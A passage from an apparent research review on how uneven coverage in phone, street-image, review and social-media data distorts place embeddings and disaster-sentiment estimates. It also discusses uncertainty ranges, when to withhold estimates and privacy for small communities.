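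The researchers examined whether urban form could explain the differences in prediction accuracy between cities. Crime was harder to predict in denser cities, with a rank correlation of −0.71, but with only six cities, a correlation that strong would occur by chance more than one time in ten. They also chose their test neighbourhoods at random, and the *CityRep* results suggest that scores from such tests overestimate accuracy for neighbourhoods far from any with known values. They did not test a predictor on a metropolitan area missing from its training data.

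The scores changed little from year to year, so Gong and colleagues conclude that the embeddings mostly capture slow-changing features of a place rather than short-lived shocks. That makes them useful for tracking poverty but less suited to studying disasters, which are short-lived. An annual embedding of Altadena can describe its houses and hillsides, but it can't show whether residents were frightened on one night in January.

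### Phones, street photos and reviews are uneven too

Movement data changes from day to day, so it complements satellite images, and it is also an input to the disaster-sentiment method. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara, 2025) uses a month of phone-location records from about two million people in the ten largest US cities. In New York, 20% of the users produced about 60% of the records. Data was about as unequally distributed among users as income is among the city's residents.

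The researchers assigned users to home census tracts and used each tract's demographics to predict its median number of records per user. Demographics explained between 37% (San Jose) and 65% (San Antonio) of the variation. In all ten cities, tracts with more poverty or more Black residents tended to produce less data, but the size of the reduction varied widely. Poverty was associated with a reduction of up to 14.5% in Phoenix and up to 4.9% in San Jose, relative to each city's median tract. A high share of Black residents was associated with a reduction of up to 16.4% in Los Angeles and up to 1.4% in San Jose.

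A high share of graduates was associated with up to 7% less data in New York but up to 24.6% more in San Antonio. Applying a correction for education learned in New York to San Antonio would therefore increase the bias there.

Den Nijs and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training a model of the bias on nine cities and applying it to the tenth. It did considerably worse on five cities, including New York and Los Angeles, than on the cities it was trained on, and as well or better on the other five. They suggest that a universal correction is unfeasible, but these mixed results don't support so strong a conclusion. However, their scoring allowed for a linear adjustment of the predictions, so it may have hidden errors in the overall level of data.

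They also argue that post-stratification cannot repair the problem, because it concerns how much data each person supplies as well as who is included. Giving every user equal weight would stop the heaviest users from dominating, but it wouldn't recover trips that phones with few records never logged.

A place with little data in one source can have plenty in another. Sun and colleagues use Staten Island as an example of data scarcity, but its residents produce a lot of phone data. The New Yorkers with the most phone records made far more trips there, and far fewer in Manhattan, than those with the fewest. Residents of large parts of Brooklyn, by contrast, typically produce little phone data.

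Street photos have a different pattern of gaps. *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data* (Alpherts, Ghebreab and Van Noord, 2025) compares the locations of images from Google Street View and Mapillary, a service to which volunteers upload photos, with an even spread along every road in 28 cities. Google covers nearly every street in Los Angeles, but a suburban street in an over-photographed area such as Beverly Hills can have 12 to 14 images, while a similar street in Compton may have only four or five. Checking only whether each street has a photo would miss this difference, and training a model on every image would give more weight to Beverly Hills.

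Wealth does not always explain such gaps. In Johannesburg, a map of household income matched the distribution of Google's images no better than an even spread did. Google has relatively few images of Soweto and relatively many of Midrand and Randburg, while Mapillary shows the reverse.

Alpherts and colleagues studied how gaps arise by interviewing six people involved in photographing Amsterdam for the city government, which wants to cover every neighbourhood equally. Drivers who meet an obstruction often have to come back another day, and the software removes near-duplicate photos only if they were taken on the same day. Busy central streets therefore end up with extra images. Since 2023, three contractors have photographed separate parts of the city, with cameras of different resolutions and partly in different months. In a model trained on these photos, differences between cameras or seasons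 could appear as differences between neighbourhoods.

Reviews bring back the problem of uneven data because they depend on people writing them. *Reviews in motion* (2022) found that the number of reviews per business on Yelp, a review site for shops and restaurants, varied with an area's population density and income. Yelp's software also tended to recommend a larger share of the reviews in denser and richer areas, so filtering can add to the imbalance.

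An embedding learned from reviews would have the same gaps. For a town with two cafés and a handful of reviews, it would mostly reflect the few customers who happened to write them.

### Removing place information from an embedding

Satellite images cover cities and countryside alike, but models do not represent both equally well. A model may recognise a straight, paved road with lane markings but miss a winding dirt track. *Mitigating Urban-Rural Disparities in Contrastive Representation Learning with Satellite Imagery* (Zhang and Chunara, 2022) introduces FairDCL, a method meant to reduce such gaps by removing urban–rural differences from the embeddings during training.

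The starting point is an image encoder that learns without labels. It receives two altered versions of the same image, for example with different colours, and learns to give them similar embeddings while keeping those of other images apart. Zhang and Chunara add small networks, called discriminators, that measure how much the encoder's internal features reveal about whether an image is urban or rural. The encoder's penalty is

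L = L_contrast + α × (sum of the estimated urban–rural information at each level),

with α set to 0.5. The discriminators train for 20 rounds before each update of the encoder, so that they become good at detecting the difference. The encoder then changes its features to make detection harder. The penalty applies at several levels of the network because removing the information only from the final output leaves much of it in the earlier levels, which the next step also uses.

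That next step is to label each pixel as road, forest, building or another type of land. Zhang and Chunara tested it on images from three Chinese cities and from Slovenia. For each class, they divided the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number that either the model or the human annotators assigned to that class, then averaged the results over the classes. In the table, the scores for the better-served group are calculated from the published averages.

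| Measure | China, before | China, with FairDCL | Slovenia, before | Slovenia, with FairDCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse-served group | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Better-served group (calculated) | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.235 | 0.233 |
| Overall score | 0.539 | 0.540 | 0.220 | 0.225 |
| Gap, relative to the worse-served group | 16.5% | 12.7% | 15.0% | 7.6% |

FairDCL cut the gap by about a quarter in China and by half in Slovenia without lowering the overall score, but scores fell slightly for the group that the original model served better. In China, that group lost 0.008, nearly as much as the other group gained, so almost half of the narrowing came from lower scores in the better-served group. In Slovenia, most of it came from improvement in the worse-served group.

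The Chinese training data contained almost equal numbers of urban and rural images (5,845 and 5,572), so a shortage of one kind can't explain the original gap. The gap resembles the structural bias that Johnson and colleagues found in text-based locators, which balanced data did little to fix. FairDCL also narrowed the gap when Zhang and Chunara made the training data uneven, from 17.0% to 12.2% with 35% urban images and from 14.7% to 12.8% with 68% urban images.

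These tests concern land cover, not people. A model can label a road correctly without distinguishing cities from villages. But whether an area is urban is closely tied to how many people live there, so an embedding that doesn't capture this distinction would be a poor basis for predicting population.

Sentiment can depend on place too. Removing place information would help if a sentiment model wrongly reacted to a town's name, but it would hurt if the same words meant different things in different towns, as "still here" did in the earlier two-city example.

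### Using place information to choose donors

Unlike FairDCL, a method for choosing donor cities has to keep the differences between places in its embeddings, because those differences determine which cities' data to borrow. If developers removed urban–rural information from a city embedding, the method could match a farming village with the centre of Los Angeles. They could still use both approaches in one system by removing unwanted associations with place names from the text embeddings and keeping place information in a separate city embedding. Neither FairDCL nor the disaster-sentiment study tests that combination.

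UrbanVerse provides some evidence that similarity between embeddings helps in choosing which districts to borrow data from. To estimate a value for a district, its predictor first finds the five districts with the most similar embeddings among those with known values. It averages their values, giving more weight to closer matches, and uses the result as a first guess. When Sun and colleagues replaced the five with randomly chosen districts, the predictions for New York got worse, and in most cases they were worse than with no first guess.

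The disaster-sentiment study lacks this kind of comparison with random donors. The comparison supports the general idea for outcomes such as crime and population, but these are likely to follow the mix of shops, homes and offices more closely than feelings about a fire do.

Liu and colleagues' results for transfers between countries suggest the same. The gain was larger when the source country's average AlphaEarth embedding was more similar to the target city's, and when the two were geographically closer. Liu and colleagues analysed similarity and distance separately, so their results do not show whether embeddings identify good source countries better than distance does. Simply choosing another country on the same continent would have helped in 26 of 28 cases.

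## How should agencies use estimates for places with few posts?

An agency can use an estimate based on a few posts to decide where to look next, but not to decide how much help a place needs. Ma and colleagues intend their sentiment estimates to prompt local checks, not to determine automatically who gets aid. But a busy emergency manager might skip those checks.

### How missing posts could lead to missing help

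If a storm hit a town whose residents post little, an emergency manager would see few posts, conclude that the town was coping, and send crews and supplies elsewhere. Nobody would discover the mistake, because the posts needed to reveal it wouldn't exist.

Good evidence shows that badly hit places can produce few posts. *Examining data imbalance in crowdsourced reports for improving flash flood situational awareness* (Esparza, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of Hurricane Sandy in which Staten Island produced little Twitter activity, although about half the deaths occurred there. Ranking New York's boroughs by tweets would have placed Staten Island far too low.

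The later steps are supported mostly by argument rather than evidence. In *Mind the Gaps*, a dissertation on missing crisis data, Samuels (2020) notes that the Red Cross and the United Nations' humanitarian office have used software that monitors social media, but gives no case in which this software led either to send help to the wrong place. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not link sentiment or movement to any failure in the response.

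It is easy to read too much into other evidence. The abstract of *Are vulnerable communities digitally left behind in social responses to natural disasters?* (2019) reports a finding about tweeting before Sandy, not about aid, but Esparza and colleagues cite the paper as showing that vulnerable communities did not get the resources they needed after the storm. They also cite Madianou (2015), who found that a year after Typhoon Haiyan in the Philippines, many low-income participants were still in temporary housing, while middle-class users of social media had recovered better. Income alone could explain much of that difference.

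### Does a drop in posting signal damage?

Samuels tested whether sudden silence can itself be a warning, using about 1.1 million geotagged tweets from the 2017 hurricane season. The study divided nine cities and their surroundings into nearly 7,000 hexagons of 10 km² and compared each one's tweets during a hurricane with a six-week baseline:

δ = (tweets now − average tweets in the baseline) / standard deviation in the baseline.

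The raw score δ is high only where tweeting rises, while its absolute value, |δ|, is high where tweeting rises or falls sharply. Samuels compared both with the worst damage that FEMA inspectors recorded in each hexagon. The table gives the rank correlations for the day of greatest damage. Asterisks mark those that were not statistically significant.

| City | Hurricane | Damage and δ | Damage and absolute δ |
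|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | Harvey | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Beaumont | Harvey | −0.07* | 0.25 |
| Florida Keys | Irma | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| Miami | Irma | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Fort Myers | Irma | −0.14 | 0.15 |
| Tampa | Irma | −0.04* | −0.02* |
| Jacksonville | Irma | 0.06* | 0.04* |
| Biloxi | Nate | −0.17 | 0.18 |
| Mobile | Nate | −0.08* | 0.16 |

Samuels concludes that counting drops in tweeting as well as rises tracked damage better in seven of the nine cities. In four of those seven, however, damage was worse where tweeting fell further, so δ alone was about as informative if lower values were taken to indicate more damage. In Houston, damage was slightly worse where tweeting rose. An agency watching a storm approach would not know which pattern to expect, and even the strongest correlation is weak.

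The drops also have several possible causes. More than 6 million people evacuated before Irma, so some of the drop in posts from the Keys and Miami may have come from people who were safe elsewhere. Samuels found that the drops did not match evacuation zones, and Houston and Beaumont had no comprehensive evacuation order. But the tweets cannot show whether people lost power, left or chose not to post.

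Population density may explain part of the correlation. A hexagon with many tweets can lose more of them, and one with many buildings is more likely to contain at least one that was destroyed. Both measures would then be higher in built-up areas, even if the damage did not stop anyone from tweeting.

The method works worst in places with few posts. If tweets arrive at random, a town that averages four every eight hours will have none in only 2% of eight-hour periods, so silence is unusual. A town that averages one will have none in 37% of them, so an evening without tweets during a hurricane is hard to tell from an ordinary quiet evening.

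A devastated place can also appear active. Samuels dropped Puerto Rico from the analysis because an unusually high share of the tweets placed there after Hurricane Maria seemed to have false locations. The island had lost nearly all its power and communications at the time.

### Who falls silent

In a separate analysis in the same dissertation, Samuels examined whether the silence was evenly spread across Houston. The analysis used 13 measures of social vulnerability, such as poverty, disability and lack of insurance, to predict tweets per resident in 213 damaged areas of 5 km² each. The measures explained 9.7% of the variation between areas in normal times, 33% on the day Harvey first made landfall and 41% two days later, when flooding was worst. On that day, most of the measures were associated with less tweeting.

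A correction based on each area's usual number of tweets would therefore have been wrong when it was most needed. The analysis of 213 areas also excludes the quietest places, which had no tweets in the baseline period.

According to Esparza and colleagues, Xiao, Huang and Wu (2015) found that socio-economic factors predicted the number of tweets about Hurricane Sandy from New York neighbourhoods better than population or damage did. *The effect of intra-urban mobility flows on the spatial heterogeneity* (Camargo de Andrade, Porto de Albuquerque and colleagues, 2021) reports that tweets increased with income up to a point and then declined. A manager who assumed that only poor areas post little would therefore misread low counts from some rich areas.

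### Rain in São Paulo

Damage is hard to measure during a disaster, but weather radar measures rain everywhere in a city. Camargo de Andrade and colleagues used radar data to test how well tweets track rainfall in different parts of São Paulo. They collected geotagged tweets from November 2016 to June 2017 and kept the 4,238 that contained one of five Portuguese words for rain or rainy weather. For each 30 km² hexagon, they calculated the daily share of tweets about rain and correlated it with daily rainfall.

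The correlation reached 0.6 or more only in the central areas where the city's wealth is concentrated, and it fell towards the outskirts. A model based on population, income and travel between areas explained 80% of the variation in these correlations. In that model, doubling an area's average income is associated with an increase of about 0.09 in the correlation, and doubling its population with an increase of about 0.03, before any influence from connected areas.

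In a 2025 essay for IJURR, an urban-studies journal, Porto de Albuquerque calls the outskirts "sensor deserts" and attributes them mainly to commuting, since many residents travel to the centre for work and post from there during the day. Porto de Albuquerque rejects access to phones as the explanation, whereas the 2021 paper describes a persistent digital divide between rich and poor areas. The model's explanatory power was 77% in a version that linked neighbouring areas and only 80% with commuting data added. The model did not include phone access, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

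A shortage of tweets could also produce the pattern. About one geotagged tweet in 290 mentioned rain. Even if the share rose to one in 50 on wet days, an area with ten tweets a day would have none about rain on 82% of those days. The correlation between its rain tweets and the radar data would be low even if its residents reacted to rain the same way as people in the centre.

The study was part of an attempt to use such data in practice. Porto de Albuquerque began working with Brazil's disaster-monitoring centre in 2013, hoping that tweets could fill the gaps between rain gauges. According to the essay, using tweets as planned would have detected rain in rich areas but not in poor ones. Radar data revealed the problem, which a city without radar could easily have missed.

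### Flood reports from residents and drivers

Dedicated reporting systems have similar gaps. Esparza and colleagues compared flood damage claims held by FEMA with calls to 311 city hotlines and drivers' alerts on Waze, a navigation app. They studied Tropical Storm Imelda (2019) in Harris County, which includes most of Houston, and Hurricane Ida (2021) in New York City. In both places they found clusters with high damage but few reports, and others with low damage but many reports.

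Damage predicted 311 reports much better in New York than in Harris County. Adding damage to a model based on population raised the share of variation in reports explained across census tracts from 1% to 19% in New York, but only from 1% to 3% in Harris County. With four social measures also added, the models explained only 22% in New York and 7% in Harris County.

In Esparza and colleagues' study, tracts with more single-parent households produced fewer reports of both kinds in Harris County but more in New York. Once the model included damage, the share of minority residents had a significant association only with 311 reports in New York. These results do not consistently support the study's conclusion that the reports under-represent areas with more minority residents and single-parent households. A correction learned from one storm could therefore make the map for the next one worse.

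The two kinds of report sometimes disagreed. One part of New York had many Waze alerts but few 311 calls, perhaps because Waze users report flooded roads and 311 callers report problems near their homes. The damage figures have gaps too. Esparza and colleagues suggest that some areas with many reports but few claims may have had uninsured damage. A disagreement between sources does not show which one is right, but it is a good reason to send someone to look.

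### What to show beside an estimate

Ma and colleagues propose that a map should show how many posts support each city's estimate, how completely they cover the area, how they divide among the sentiments, and whether the city is under-represented relative to its population. If an estimate borrows evidence from other cities, the map should name those cities and the characteristics that made them count as similar. It should also give a range where possible and let users compare the estimates before and after borrowing. It should show movement and sentiment separately rather than merge them into one score, because low movement can mean that people are safe at home or that they are trapped.

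The paper presents these ideas as design implications and does not test them on users. Its own results show why they are needed, because it reports percentages for Merced without the number of posts each is based on.

The table adds a 95% interval to each estimate, calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The post counts for Merced and Tulare were inferred earlier from the published percentages, and Colby is the invented city whose evacuated residents rarely posted.

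| Place | Posts | Share negative | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merced, own posts | 2 | 50% | 9–91% |
| Tulare, own posts | 11 | 55% | 28–79% |
| Tulare, with borrowed posts counted as its own | 77 | 26% | 17–37% |
| Colby, own posts | 4,491 | 23% | 22–24% |

Counting posts borrowed from similar cities as local makes Tulare's range much narrower, but most of the added certainty is about those other cities. A fair range must also allow for differences between cities. If similar cities typically differ by 15 percentage points, Tulare's range widens to about 27 points either side of 26%, which is no narrower than the range from its own 11 posts.

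Colby has the narrowest range, but that range misses the true share of 35%. The map would reveal this problem only if it showed evacuated residents' share of the posts alongside their share of the population. Agencies know where they have ordered evacuations, so they could calculate both shares wherever posts have precise enough locations.

### When to leave a place blank

Ma and colleagues do not say when a system should decline to give an estimate. One simple rule is to require a minimum number of local posts. With 30 posts, the standard error is still up to 9 percentage points, and with 100 it is up to 5.

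A more useful rule would be to withhold an estimate when its range includes the threshold for a decision. Suppose an agency phones local officials in any town where more than 40% of posts are negative. Tulare's own posts give a range of 28% to 79%, so the town could be above or below the threshold. The agency should then withhold the estimate and phone the officials anyway.

Leaving a place blank on the map can cause the same mistake as showing a low count if people read the blank as "no problem". Ma and colleagues cite visualisation research showing that hiding missing observations can bias how people interpret a display. The map should therefore mark these places as unknown, and the agency should add them to a list of places to contact, starting where the wind, flood or fire was most severe so that the order doesn't depend on who posted.

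Ma and colleagues suggest checking estimates against emergency calls, demand for shelters, power cuts, traffic, damage assessments and reports from local organisations. These sources also miss people, because emergency calls need a working phone and shelter counts include only those who reach a shelter. Damage surveys can come too late for a rescue; the FEMA assessments Samuels used took place two to five days after landfall.

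An agency should also contact some quiet places at random, because checking only the places that look bad would never reveal those wrongly judged to be fine. The New York incident model similarly relied on inspections that complaints had not prompted. If the agency contacts 20 quiet places and none needs help, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of all quiet places do. If three need help, people who need help are missing from the map, and the agency should widen its search.

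### Is a poor estimate better than none?

Emergency managers rarely have timely and specific information during a disaster, as Samuels points out, so waiting for good data can mean acting without any. Imperfect posts can also supplement better sources. Restrepo-Estrada, Camargo de Andrade and colleagues (2017) found that adding a rainfall signal from social media to official rainfall figures improved their streamflow simulations for flood monitoring. However, later research from the same group found that the posts worked poorly in the outskirts.

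The argument against using these estimates is that a filled-in map can remove an agency's reason to check conditions there directly. Borrowing replaces an obvious gap in Merced with a colour that looks like any other city's. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Samuels tested how managers respond to such a map, so this danger is plausible but unproven.

Whether a rough estimate helps depends largely on what the agency would do without it. It might prompt a call to Merced if the agency would otherwise have ignored the city, but a reassuring estimate could do harm if it stopped the agency from calling because it had heard nothing. A cautious compromise is to let a weak estimate move a place up the list for checking but never down.

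### The privacy cost of filling the gaps

Collecting more posts from small communities would improve the estimates but make residents easier to identify. If a town has 12 posts and a map divides them by day, neighbourhood and sentiment, some categories will contain posts from only one person. A post showing that a family has left home could also help a burglar. Ma and colleagues propose "privacy-preserving access to representative posts", but do not explain how it would work. Removing the author's name may not be enough to hide their identity, because anyone can search for the exact words of a public post.

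Hiding small numbers helps only if nobody can work them out. If the published counts are 312 posts for a county and 300 in total for all but one of its towns, the hidden count must be 12. An agency could instead publish broad ranges, such as "fewer than 30 posts", for both the county and its towns, which would still warn users when an estimate is based on few posts.

Privacy protections also make local estimates harder to check. FEMA publishes the locations of its damage claims to only one decimal place of latitude and longitude, or about 11 km from north to south. Esparza and colleagues therefore had claims for census tracts but not for the smaller block groups inside them. They divided each tract's claims among its block groups by area, which assumes that damage was spread evenly across the tract. The resulting figures would not show damage concentrated on one flooded street in a mostly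 dry tract.

Agencies can instead ask residents to collect data. In the Waterproofing Data project, which Porto de Albuquerque describes in the IJURR essay, researchers and residents of Brazilian favelas and informal settlements designed a flood-reporting app and a school curriculum. Participants measure rain with gauges made from plastic bottles and record the effects of floods. More than 40 schools across Brazil have used the approach, and schools in Colombia and Burundi are piloting it. The measurements come from neighbourhoods that the tweets did not cover, and participants know what they are contributing to. The essay does not report how accurate the measurements are.
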